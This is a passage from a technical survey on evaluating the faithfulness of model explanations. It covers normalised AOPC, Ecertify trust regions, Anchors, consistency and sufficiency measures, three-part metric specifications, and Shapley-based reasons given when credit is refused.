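They used two simple models with four inputs, each either 0 or 1. Model A multiplies its inputs by 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 and adds the results. Model B does the same with 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. When every input is 1, both models output 1, and the multipliers are the true importance scores.

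Removing A's inputs one at a time in the correct order lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. For B the totals are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but B's scores higher because B relies on fewer inputs. If the hospital set its threshold at 0.8, no explanation of A could pass.

To correct for this, Edin and colleagues rescale each score by the model's attainable range.

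normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose an explanation method makes the same mistake on both models and swaps the two most important inputs.

| Model | Falls in output after the swap | AOPC | Attainable range | Normalised AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.725 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.775 | 0.35 to 0.90 | 0.77 |

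The method looks more faithful on B by raw score, but more faithful on A after normalisation. The normalised result makes more sense, because the swap on A reverses two inputs of similar weight (0.4 and 0.3), while the swap on B puts a minor input (0.2) above the one that dominates the output (0.7).

When inputs interact, two models' ranges of possible faithfulness scores may not overlap at all. Edin and colleagues built one model in which either of two inputs was enough to produce an effect and another in which both were necessary. Possible scores ran from 0.325 to 0.6 for the first model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the second, so even the worst explanation of the second scored higher than the best explanation of the first.

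They found the same problem in twelve trained language models. On very short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second. They identified eleven published studies that compared AOPC scores across models, including Chrysostomou and Aletras's, and suggested that those studies' conclusions may need to be re-examined.

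Normalisation often changed the order of the models but had much less effect on the order of explanation methods within a model. On one news dataset, model rankings by comprehensiveness before and after normalisation had a correlation of only 0.25, where 1 means the same order, while the correlation for method rankings was 0.90. A hospital that only wants the best available method for its own classifier can probably use the raw scores. But it needs the range to tell whether the best method is any good, or to choose between two classifiers partly on how well it can explain them.

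Finding the exact range requires trying every order of removal, and even ten words can be removed in more than 3.6 million orders. Edin and colleagues therefore used a search that keeps only the most promising partial orders at each step. Keeping five was enough for most of their datasets, but the news dataset needed 1,000.

A normalised score measures how close an explanation comes to the best result the metric allows, so any fault in the metric remains, including any caused by how the metric alters the text. If a model's range is very narrow, such as 0.50 to 0.52, a trivial difference of 0.01 covers half the normalised scale.

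### Who decides what is sufficient

Jacovi and Goldberg left open who should set the standard for "sufficiently faithful". A method that does no better than a random ordering has failed, and no method can exceed the highest attainable score, but the scores alone don't determine where the standard should fall between these limits.

Ranking methods against each other does not show whether any of them is faithful enough to use. Chan and colleagues rescale each score so that the worst method in a comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1, but even the best may be too unfaithful to use. The rescaled score also depends on which methods are compared. If three methods have a comprehensiveness of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, the middle one gets 0.5. Without the weakest method, the middle one gets 0, although its explanations are the same.

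Madsen and colleagues tried several wordings of their requests and considered it a significant problem if even one produced unfaithful explanations. They justify this standard by arguing that ordinary users will phrase a request in their own way and may not question the explanation they get. The standard is much stricter than an average, which could hide a complete failure on one common wording.

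The right threshold also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. If a doctor uses highlighted words to find the relevant passage and then reads it, a wrong highlight does little harm. If the hospital uses the same highlights to justify refusing a treatment, a wrong one could do serious harm. The method, model and task are the same in both cases, so no one can judge from a grade for that combination alone whether the method is good enough.

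The people who choose the threshold may not be the ones harmed by a bad explanation. The method's developer benefits from a low threshold, and the hospital may want to keep a system it has already paid for, but the patient suffers the consequences. At a minimum, the hospital should set the threshold and publish its reasons before it sees the scores. To justify a particular number, it would also need to know how much worse decisions become as the score falls, which none of these studies measured. Measuring this would not break Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against inferring faithfulness from users' performance, because the metric would still measure faithfulness, and users' decisions would show only how faithful the explanations need to be.

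## The view that faithfulness should be graded by region of the input space

A score for one model on one task is still an average over many inputs. Suppose an explanation method scores 0.9 on the 60% of the hospital's notes that mention diabetes outright, and 0.15 on the other 40%, where the signs are scattered through the text. The average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60, which is far from the score of any individual note. If the hospital requires an average of at least 0.5, it will accept explanations that are almost worthless for 40% of its notes, and if it requires 0.7, it will reject a method that works well for the other 60%.

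Grading within regions of the input space, as Jacovi and Goldberg proposed, would avoid both mistakes. A method that fails in general can still be useful if people can tell which inputs it works on. Here the hospital could tell by searching each note for the word "diabetes". If nobody could tell the two kinds of note apart, knowing that 60% of the explanations were good would not help much.

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) splits an explanation's error in the same way:

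overall error = (share of inputs inside the region × error inside) + (share outside × error outside)

If the hospital counts error as 1 minus the score, the overall error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.40. A small error inside the region doesn't limit the error outside it, so an explanation can be accurate where people need it and still score poorly overall.

### Growing a region around one example

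Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, ask how far from a single example its explanation still holds. Their method, Ecertify, needs an explanation that can be applied to other inputs, such as LIME's linear formula, which multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. Ecertify applies the example's formula, unchanged, to neighbouring inputs and compares the results with the model's outputs.

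fidelity(x) = 1 − |g(x) − e(x)|

Here g(x) is the model's output for a neighbour x, and e(x) is the result of applying the original example's explanation to x. With a threshold of 0.75, the explanation may be off by at most 0.25. The region is a hypercube containing every input whose features all lie within w of the example's. Ecertify looks for the largest w at which no input in the hypercube falls below the threshold.

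1. Sample inputs from a starting box and calculate the fidelity of each.
2. If they all meet the threshold, treat the box as certified and try a wider one. Double w, or go halfway to the upper limit if an earlier failure has set one.
3. If any input falls below the threshold, use it to set a new upper limit, and try a box halfway between the last certified one and that limit.
4. Stop after a fixed number of rounds (ten in the experiments) and report the largest certified box.

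For example, a box with w = 0.5 might pass and one with w = 1.0 might fail because of an input at 0.7. Ecertify would then try 0.6, and if that passed, 0.65. After certifying a box, it samples only the shell between that box and the next.

Dhurandhar and colleagues compare three ways of using a budget of Q queries in each box. Uniform sampling spreads them evenly. Incremental sampling queries inputs near randomly chosen centres, doubling the number of centres each round and making fewer queries around each. Adaptive sampling also uses centres, but it repeatedly drops the half that look least likely to lead to a failure and concentrates its queries around the rest.

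The first test of Ecertify used an artificial model for which the correct answer was known. The explanation gave every feature three-quarters of its true weight, so the errors added up across features and the correct half-width was 1 divided by the number of features. The table shows the average results with 10,000 queries per box.

| Features | Correct w | Uniform | Incremental | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
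| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.117 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000089 | 0.000091 | 0.000094 |

With 10,000 features, uniform sampling took about 5 seconds, adaptive sampling 88 and incremental sampling 113. An existing optimisation tool adapted for comparison took 73 minutes to reach a similar answer.

### Results on credit applications

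Dhurandhar and colleagues also used Ecertify on images, heart data and a set of credit applications with 23 features. They compared LIME with SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among the features by a rule from game theory. LIME's boxes were usually much larger, but a larger box does not make an explanation more faithful to the example at its centre. For one applicant, LIME's fidelity was 0.87 at the centre, while SHAP's is typically 1 there but falls off sooner. The two methods also ranked different features as most important. For another applicant, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at the centre, so LIME had no region, but SHAP had one.

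A certified explanation could also save work, because people could reuse it for other applicants in the box. In one experiment, roughly a tenth of the usual number of LIME explanations covered the whole dataset, which saved about 80% of the queries. But an applicant counted as covered if the top 60% of features, as LIME ranked them, lay inside the box, even if the rest did not. When the researchers raised this threshold to 80%, each box covered almost no other applicants. The certificate applies only to inputs that lie entirely inside the box, so it did not apply to most of the applicants counted as covered at 60%. Average fidelity for these applicants still stayed above 0.75, and this measurement, rather than the certificate, is the evidence that reuse worked.

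On average, explanations computed separately for applicants inside the box shared 85% of their top five features with the certified explanation, compared with 77% for random applicants outside it. Dhurandhar and colleagues describe the outside group as much worse, but the gap is modest.

### What the guarantee depends on

Ecertify can check only a sample of the inputs in a box, so it may miss a failure. Let f* be the lowest fidelity anywhere in the box, and F the share of the box whose fidelity is within a small tolerance of f*. One uniform query misses that share with probability 1 − F. All Q queries miss it with probability (1 − F)^Q, which is at most exp(−QF). Therefore

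P(the lowest fidelity found is within the tolerance of f*) ≥ 1 − exp(−QF)

With 1,000 queries and F = 0.005, the probability is at least 0.99. With F = 0.0005, this lower bound drops to 0.39, and raising it to 0.99 again would take about 9,200 queries. A model's failures are therefore hardest to detect when they occur only in a small part of the box.

F is unknown in practice because it depends on the unknown f*. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it by fitting a smooth curve to the fidelities they sampled and substituting either the lowest fidelity found or the threshold for f*. For LIME on one photograph, with adaptive sampling, the estimated guarantee was about 0.96 after 100 queries and 1.00 after 1,000. But if the queries missed a pocket of failures, the curve does not reflect it. They call the threshold the conservative substitute, which is true only if the box is sound. If the box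 contains failures, f* is below the threshold, so the substitution overestimates F in the very case that the guarantee is supposed to rule out.

The paper also uses extreme value statistics to derive a guarantee that does not require F. On the artificial model with 10,000 features and 10,000 uniform queries, this guarantee was 0.07, while the estimate based on F was 1.00. Both are meant as lower limits, so they do not contradict each other, but they would give a user very different levels of confidence.

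F can be extremely small even in that artificial test. With 100 features, a box twice the correct width fails only where most of the features have moved the same way, so that their errors add up instead of cancelling out. A uniform query has less than a one in a trillion chance of landing there, so 10,000 queries would almost certainly all miss the failures. Yet uniform sampling reported the correct width, probably because of how Ecertify sets its upper limit after a failure. It uses the smallest distance that any feature of the failing input had moved beyond the certified box, which is usually tiny when there are 100 features. Dhurandhar and colleagues found that using the average or largest distance instead overestimated the width when there were many features. The accuracy in the table may therefore come more from this cautious limit than from the sampling that the formula describes.

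Even a perfect certificate would cover only the match between the explanation's outputs and the model's, which two different reasoning processes can share.

### Regions defined by a rule

A region can be the set of inputs that satisfy a rule, rather than a box. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explained a prediction with a rule that keeps the prediction the same, whatever else changes in the input. For the review "This movie is not bad", which the classifier called positive, the rule was that the words "not" and "bad" are both present. The region is every text that satisfies the rule, so a reader can check whether a new text belongs to it. LIME gave no such boundary. Its explanation of one review made "not" look like a positive word, which was false for another review.

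They measure a rule A for an input x by two quantities, where z is a random variation of x.

precision(A) = P(the model predicts the same for z as for x, given that A applies to z)

coverage(A) = P(A applies to z)

The method varies a text by replacing words outside the rule with others of the same part of speech, choosing words of similar meaning more often. The search starts with an empty rule, adds one condition at a time, and keeps sampling until there is high confidence that the precision is at least 0.95. It selects the qualifying rule with the widest coverage.

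Rules with high precision can have very low coverage. On data about released prisoners, the rules for a neural network had an average precision of 93.4% on new cases but applied to only 1.1% of them. On loan data, the rules for a simpler model reached 99.7% and applied to 28.6%. When a prediction is close to the boundary between two classes, the rule may become so specific that it hardly generalises. For example, the search needed nine conditions to explain a prediction, made with a probability of only 0.57, that someone earned more than $50,000.

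A study with 26 students suggests why a clear boundary matters. The students predicted how a model would answer questions about a picture, and could say "I don't know". For one picture, students who had seen a single LIME explanation answered 71.5% of the time and were right in 57.5% of those cases. After seeing an anchor instead, they answered 31.9% of the time and were right in 93.0% of those cases. Students were applying the LIME explanations where those explanations did not hold.

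An anchor with a precision of 0.95 may fail on one in twenty inputs in its region, while Ecertify aims for a box with no failures. The anchor's weaker requirement is easier to verify, because failures common enough to violate it will also turn up in a modest sample. But someone who relies on an anchor for a single decision can't know whether it fails for that decision.

### Regions defined by a shared explanation

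In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) extended this idea to other kinds of explanation and defined two measures. Both use a second input, x′, drawn from the inputs people will meet in practice.

consistency at x = P(the model predicts the same for x′ as for x, given that both have the same explanation)

sufficiency at x = P(the model predicts the same for x′ as for x, given that the explanation of x also applies to x′)

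This "sufficiency" is a probability, not the fall in the model's score when only the rationale is kept, so higher is better. For anchors, it equals precision. Suppose the explanation for one positive review is the word "superb", and a second review also contains "superb" but has "dull" as its explanation. If the model calls the second review negative, the sufficiency of "superb" falls, but its consistency doesn't change because the two reviews have different explanations.

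Dasgupta and colleagues tested four ways of highlighting words for a simple classifier of film reviews, using samples of 1,000.

| Words highlighted | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| The anchor | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Every word | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The order of the first three rows makes sense, but the zeros in the last row are wrong. Two reviews with exactly the same words must get the same prediction from this model, so both true values are 1. The estimates are zero because no two reviews were identical, and an explanation that occurs only once counts as zero.

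SHAP has the same problem. Its scores for an input add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two inputs with identical scores must have the same output. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP's consistency is therefore perfect, but they estimated it at only 0.02 on a dataset about people's incomes. The estimate depended more on how they grouped the explanations than on the explanations themselves, rising to 0.95 when they rounded the scores coarsely but only to 0.11 when they rounded them more finely.

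They also split the income data into two populations, with about three-quarters of the lower earners in the first and about three-quarters of the higher earners in the second. Of four methods, Anchors had the highest consistency in the first population (0.934) and SHAP in the second (0.885). They conclude that people should check an explanation method on the population they will use it for.

### The problem of distance in text

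A box makes sense for credit applications because an income or a debt can change by a small amount. Text has no obvious equivalent. Removing "not" from "This movie is not bad" reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can keep the meaning even if it replaces nearly every word. Researchers could represent each text as a list of numbers and draw a box around those numbers. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest something similar for data with complicated structure, using the internal representation of another network. But many points in such a box might not correspond to any text a person would write, and a doctor could not tell by reading a note whether it was inside.

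Much of the recent work on explanations within regions avoids the problem by using images or numerical data. *ABLE* (2025) makes neighbours by adding a little random noise to the input, and tests how well a simple local model matches the original model on them. It tests each rival method on neighbours generated by that method's own procedure, so the regions differ and a higher score may partly reflect an easier region. *ExplainReduce* (2025) replaces a large set of local explanations with a small one, and checks their stability by applying each local model to the nearest neighbours of its example, which also requires a measure of distance. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies that the importance of individual pixels is stable under small changes to an image, and tests faithfulness separately by deleting pixels.

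*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) defines regions by the conditions in which a model operates, so it needs no measure of distance between individual texts. The conditions include how far the data have drifted since the model was tested, how scarce the data are, and how much computing power is available. A model is inside its "competence envelope" when its predictions and explanations both meet a set standard. In the paper's experiments, the predictions failed first when the data drifted, and the explanations failed first when data were scarce or the researchers compressed the model to save resources.

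This approach could suit a hospital, which can monitor drift in its notes more easily than it can define a region around each one. On texts about climate change, a warning signal based only on the incoming texts had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the model's prediction errors up to six years ahead, but that result does not show whether the signal tracks the faithfulness of explanations. Shakhovska and colleagues judge explanations by how far the model's sensitivity to each feature has moved from a reference profile, so an explanation method that was wrong from the start could still pass.

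They also prove that good predictions do not guarantee good explanations. Two models might differ only in how they treat one feature, which is always zero in the test data. One model ignores it and the other gives it a large weight. Every test of accuracy or confidence on those data will give the same result for both, although one will fail when the feature appears. Someone who can query the models freely could expose the difference by setting the feature to 1. The hospital would miss it if it tested only the notes it already had.

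In practice, the hospital would probably have to define regions by properties that staff can identify from a note, such as its length, the department it came from, or whether it names the disease. It could then average any metric over each group, but the model might not reason the same way throughout a group.

### Choosing a region after seeing the results

Anyone who can choose the region can make a poor method look good. Suppose a method is faithful on half of all notes, regardless of type. The hospital sorts 1,000 notes into 100 groups of ten. Each group has about a 1% chance of containing nine or ten faithful explanations, so the chance that at least one group does is about two in three. If the developer reports only that group, the method will look at least 90% reliable on a clearly defined kind of note.

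The remedy is to name the region in advance, or to test it again on new inputs after choosing it. Ecertify allows less of this selection than the hospital's groups do, because the user fixes the centre, shape and threshold before the search begins and only the width depends on the results. The user can still choose which examples to publish. The search for anchors compares many candidate rules, and one may look precise by luck. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore require the lower end of a confidence interval to exceed 0.95, which guards against errors from small samples but not against a change in the kind of text.

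Averaging over a large region can hide failures, as it did with the hospital's notes, while a small region may contain too few real inputs to test reliably. If 90 of 100 notes pass, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, compared with roughly 19 points if nine of ten pass. Researchers can generate as many artificial neighbours as they like, but the result then describes those neighbours rather than real inputs.

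### A region of one input

Jacovi and Goldberg included single inputs among the regions to be graded, and judges and patients care about the single case. A metric can score one input, as comprehensiveness did for "superb, moving", but one input provides no frequency from which to estimate the probability that its explanation is faithful.

The estimate has to come from other inputs, and someone must choose which ones. Suppose the explanations are faithful for 90% of short notes but only 30% of notes about children. A short note about a child belongs to both groups, and neither figure is the probability that its explanation is faithful. The hospital could test short notes about children separately, but it would face the same choice with each further detail, until no other note was similar enough to use.

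Dasgupta and colleagues prove an extreme version of this. If every input has its own explanation, two explanation methods can give identical explanations on any finite sample even though one has a consistency and sufficiency of 1 and the other 0.5, so testing by these measures cannot distinguish them. Long texts come close to this because two hospital notes, for example, will rarely have the same highlighted words, let alone the same written explanation.

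*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) presents a method that lets the user choose a confidence level, then selects parts of each image that should be enough to preserve the classifier's prediction. For some versions of the method, the share of predictions preserved on test images was close to the chosen level. At 90%, a user would expect about one explanation in ten to fail, but wouldn't know which. FaithCoT-Bench does label individual chains of thought, but people assigned those labels by judging the text.

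The hospital could therefore tell a patient that explanations of notes like this one pass the test nine times in ten, as long as it defined "like this one" and had chosen that group before looking at the scores.

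## The view that each use needs its own specification of faithfulness

Some researchers argue that faithfulness has no complete definition until someone decides what the explanation is for. A highlighted word may be necessary for the answer or only sufficient for it, and grading by task or by region does not settle which to test. A patient who hears that nine in ten explanations pass the test may reasonably ask which of these it checks.

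Jacovi and Goldberg moved towards this view soon after their first paper. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020; journal version 2021), they called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and asked that an explanation also match the causal story people read into it.

### Accurate explanations that mislead

Their examples come from two-part models like Ju and colleagues' film-review classifier, in which a selector passes some of the words to a predictor. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably received nothing else.

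Jacovi and Goldberg imagine such a model reading the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The model has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews more strongly than "disappointed", since people also write "not disappointed". Its developers trained the selector to choose the words that people would mark as reasons, and people avoid marking "Iran". The selector can then classify the review as negative because of "Iran" but pass only "disappointed" to the predictor, which labels the review negative. The answer would have been different if the film had been about Hawaii. The highlighted word was the predictor's only input, but it would mislead anyone who took it as the reason for the answer.

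In another failure, which they call a Trojan explanation, the selector encodes the label in the position or number of the highlighted words, whatever the words mean. To test whether real models leave such signals, they trained a separate classifier to guess each model's decision from the pattern of highlighting alone. On a large set of film reviews, it scored 69.1 for one model and 54.2 for another, where random guessing would score 50. They accept that this does not prove the predictors used the pattern, since people may praise and complain at different points in a review.

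Jacovi and Goldberg trace both failures to the way people understand explanations. Social scientists have found that people explain behaviour by describing a chain of causes and attributing a purpose to it. Readers do the same with models. An explanation has "aligned faithfulness" if it describes the causes accurately and the model behaves as readers take the explanation to imply. This differs from plausibility, because a reader could correctly understand that the model relied on "Iran" and still think that was a terrible reason.

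They list several things a reader might take highlighted words to mean, and group them into two roles. The words can be a summary that condenses the text before any decision, or evidence that supports a decision already made. Two-part models trained on the task guarantee neither role, because the part that selects the words may have made a hidden decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose having the model classify the full text first, then selecting some words and checking that the model gives the same answer from those words alone. This guarantees that the selected words support the answer, but the answer may still have depended on other words. In the review about Iran, "disappointed" would pass if the model labels that word negative by itself. They acknowledge that such highlights need not include all the evidence, so the method suits readers who expect some supporting evidence but not those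 who expect the main reason.

The reading that matters depends on the use. A person disputing a decision may want to show that the model ignored something, which requires highlights that include everything the model used. A developer looking for a bug may only need to know which words are enough to produce the wrong answer. Jacovi and Goldberg came up with the list of readings themselves and did not ask readers which ones they adopt.

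### The three parts of a specification

Shanklin and colleagues agree that the test should depend on the explanation's claim, and they look for the claims implicit in existing metrics. They rewrite each metric as a specification with three parts. The comparisons are the altered inputs that researchers compare with the original. The assessment rule determines which model responses count in the explanation's favour. The aggregation rule combines the results into one number.

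faithfulness of e = A[ℓ(x, x′)], taken over all the comparisons x′

Here e is the explanation, x the original input, x′ an altered input, ℓ the assessment rule and A the aggregation rule. Comprehensiveness uses only one comparison, between the original input and the input without the rationale, so there is nothing to aggregate. Its assessment rule is s(x) − s(x′).

A specification must meet four conditions. Researchers must choose the comparisons without consulting the model's responses. The assessment may depend on the model only through its scores on the original and altered inputs. Raising the assessment of one comparison must never lower the total. The explanation must affect either the comparisons or the assessment, since otherwise every explanation would get the same score. A rewritten metric must also rank all explanations exactly as the original did.

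One of the metrics, infidelity, treats an attribution as a prediction of how the model's score will change.

infidelity(φ) = the average over perturbations I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

The attribution φ is a list of numbers, one per feature, and I is a list of the amounts subtracted from the features. Multiplying each number in φ by the amount subtracted from its feature and adding the results gives φ·I, the predicted fall in the score. Infidelity is the squared gap between the predicted and actual falls, so an attribution with lower infidelity counts as more faithful.

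Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics in this way and sort them into three families.

| Family | Metric | What researchers do to the input | What counts in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Apply chosen perturbations | The attribution predicts each change in the score |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Replace random sets of features, all of one size | Larger falls go with larger summed attributions |
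| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Remove the rationale | The score falls |
| Dependence | AOPC | Remove features in steps, most important first | The score falls early |
| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features (PGI) | Add noise to the top features | The score changes, up or down |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | Keep only the rationale | The score stays high |
| Retained support and invariance | Insertion AUC | Restore features to a blurred copy, most important first | The score recovers early |
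| Retained support and invariance | Prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) | Add noise to all but the top features | The score does not change |

Seven of the eight take an average, while faithfulness correlation takes a correlation.

Small differences within a family can matter. In the film review "A thin plot, but superb acting and a moving finale", removing "thin" would probably raise the probability of "positive". That rise would lower the comprehensiveness score of an explanation that named "thin", but it would improve the explanation's score on a metric such as PGI, which counts changes in either direction. The choice of metric depends on whether the explanation should list what supported the answer or everything that affected it.

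### A proof with four features

Shanklin and colleagues construct a model to show that the choice of metric can determine which explanation scores best. The model has four features and scores 20 on the full input. Removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the score to 8, 17, 18 or 19, respectively. Some pairs of features also have a score on their own: 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4.

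They compare three attributions of the same output. Infidelity uses all four numbers, with perturbations that remove one feature at a time. The other two metrics use only the two features with the highest numbers.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
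| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) matches these drops, so its infidelity is zero. For (2, 4, 3, 1), the errors are 10, 1, 1 and 0, so the infidelity, which is the average of their squares, is 102 / 4 = 25.5. For (2, 1, 4, 3), the errors are 10, 2, 2 and 2, and the infidelity is 112 / 4 = 28.

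Sufficiency is 20 minus the score of the top two features alone, which gives 20 − 1 = 19, 20 − 7 = 13 and 20 − 6 = 14 for the three attributions. Comprehensiveness is 20 minus the score of the other two features, which gives 20 − 6 = 14, 20 − 5 = 15 and 20 − 1 = 19. The attribution with the best score differs between the two metrics.

All three results are calculated correctly. Someone who wants to know what would happen if one feature were missing should use (12, 3, 2, 1). Of the three pairs, features 2 and 3 come closest to supporting the answer on their own, and removing features 3 and 4 weakens the answer most.

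Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict only when features interact. If each feature added a fixed amount to the score, comprehensiveness would be the total for the rationale and sufficiency the total for everything else. The two would always sum to the same figure, so a rationale with higher comprehensiveness would have lower sufficiency, which is better on both measures. Infidelity could still disagree with both, because multiplying a perfect attribution by ten leaves its top two features unchanged but makes the score changes it predicts ten times too large.

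The proof needs only one invented model, so it does not show how often metrics conflict on real models. But the invented model is not bizarre, because removing a feature never raises the model's score.

### Three possible sources of disagreement

Metrics could disagree because people hold rival concepts of faithfulness, as they do of fairness, in which case they need to argue about the concept. People could also share one concept but specify it differently, and then they need to decide which specification suits the use. Or the metrics could measure the same quantity with different errors, in which case researchers need a more accurate metric.

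Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight metrics disagree mainly because they specify faithfulness differently. They consider measurement error an unlikely cause because the rewritten metrics reproduce the originals exactly and still define different quantities. They also reject rival concepts of faithfulness as the cause, because all eight metrics judge an explanation by the same standard, the model's scores on the original and altered inputs.

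That second step is weaker than it looks. The eight metrics share this standard partly because the framework admits only metrics that use it. The framework leaves out ROAR, for example, which removes supposedly important features and then retrains the model. It also leaves out the definition that an explanation is faithful only if it describes the model's internal computation.

Because an admissible specification uses only a model's outputs, it must give an explanation the same score for any two models whose outputs match on every input. It therefore would not distinguish insertion sort from merge sort, the example Lyu and colleagues used against the model assumption. This is a serious omission for anyone who defines faithfulness by how a model reached its output.

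Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness as accuracy about the model's behaviour, which makes the omission easier to accept. They also say that a dispute over whether internal computation matters would be between rival concepts. They limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for prediction models, and it is well supported within those limits. It does not show that the whole field shares one concept, and the dispute over internal computation suggests that it does not.

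Another of their arguments does not depend on the conditions of entry. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and neither a rationale nor an attribution determines by itself what that claim is. An attribution can be read as predicting changes in the score, ranking the features, or identifying only the top few. Access to the network's internals would not remove this problem. Two different algorithms fitted the small network that Méloux and colleagues searched, so anyone explaining its internals would still have to specify what kind of match they were claiming.

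### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on credit decisions, where the law requires an accurate explanation. A US creditor that refuses an application must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. This duty dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In its *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interprets the detailed rules to require that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

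Under the comment, accuracy matters more than plausibility. A creditor must disclose a real reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The creditor must include every principal reason but need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The CFPB adds that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

Banks now use machine-learning models for some of these decisions, so they need a way to extract the reasons. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), from the bank Wells Fargo, proposes a method called Baseline Shapley. It starts from the profile of an approved applicant and switches the factors, one at a time, to the refused applicant's values. It records how much each switch changes the model's score, repeats this for every possible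 order, and averages the changes for each factor. The notice then names the factors with the largest averages.

Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure contains an implicit test of faithfulness. Each comparison replaces a group of the applicant's factors with the approved profile's values. The assessment rule pairs the resulting fall in the score with the share of the named factors that were in the group, and the aggregation rule is the correlation between these two quantities. Ranking notices of the same length by this correlation gives the same order as ranking them by average Shapley value.

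They then give an example in which the ranking seems to fail the applicant. The score is the log-odds of default (the logarithm of the odds), so a higher score is worse. A short credit history and high utilisation (using most of one's available credit) together add 4, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency (missed payments) adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in score if only this factor is corrected |
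|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| High utilisation | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Delinquency | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The whole 4 comes from whichever of history and utilisation switches second. Each is second in half of the orders, so each gets 2. A notice with two reasons therefore names delinquency and inquiries, and omits history and utilisation, the two factors whose correction would help most. If the lender had recorded the applicant's utilisation wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

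Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would put history and utilisation on the notice, but this is not clearly better, because the two share a single effect and correcting both lowers the score no more than correcting one. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, calculated in log-odds for the same applicant, also give different answers.

| Factors named | Sum of Shapley values | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
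|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| History and utilisation | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Utilisation and delinquency | 5.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |

Naming utilisation and delinquency gives the best comprehensiveness, because correcting both removes 4 + 3 = 7 from the score. Naming delinquency and inquiries gives the best sufficiency, because by themselves they account for 5.5 of the total 9.5. If the applicant's score were 6 above the cut-off, only the notice naming utilisation and delinquency would list enough factors to secure approval once corrected.

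Shanklin and colleagues also point out a case where individual effects fail completely. Suppose a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are bad. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so individual effects assign it to neither factor. Baseline Shapley would split it between them.

### What the credit setting decides

The clearest guidance is on which approved profile to compare an applicant with. A notice explains why the creditor refused an application instead of approving it, so Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference applicant close to the cut-off. One purpose of the notice is to show applicants where they fell short, and a comparison with a very strong applicant does this poorly. Nair and colleagues' method allows a reference near the cut-off, but their illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each factor.

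The law supports this choice but doesn't require it. The CFPB gives two examples of acceptable methods, one that compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score and one that compares the applicant with all applicants. It also accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to either.

Even among references near the cut-off, the choice of reference can change the explanation for the same applicant and model. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a simulated applicant who has a recent serious delinquency and uses 53% of the available revolving credit. Delinquency accounts for the largest part of the gap between this applicant and a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed. Revolving credit use accounts for the largest part when the comparison is with passing applicants whose payment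 histories were more like this applicant's, and who used 27% of their credit on average. Sudjianto also worked on the Wells Fargo method, so this finding comes from the same line of research.

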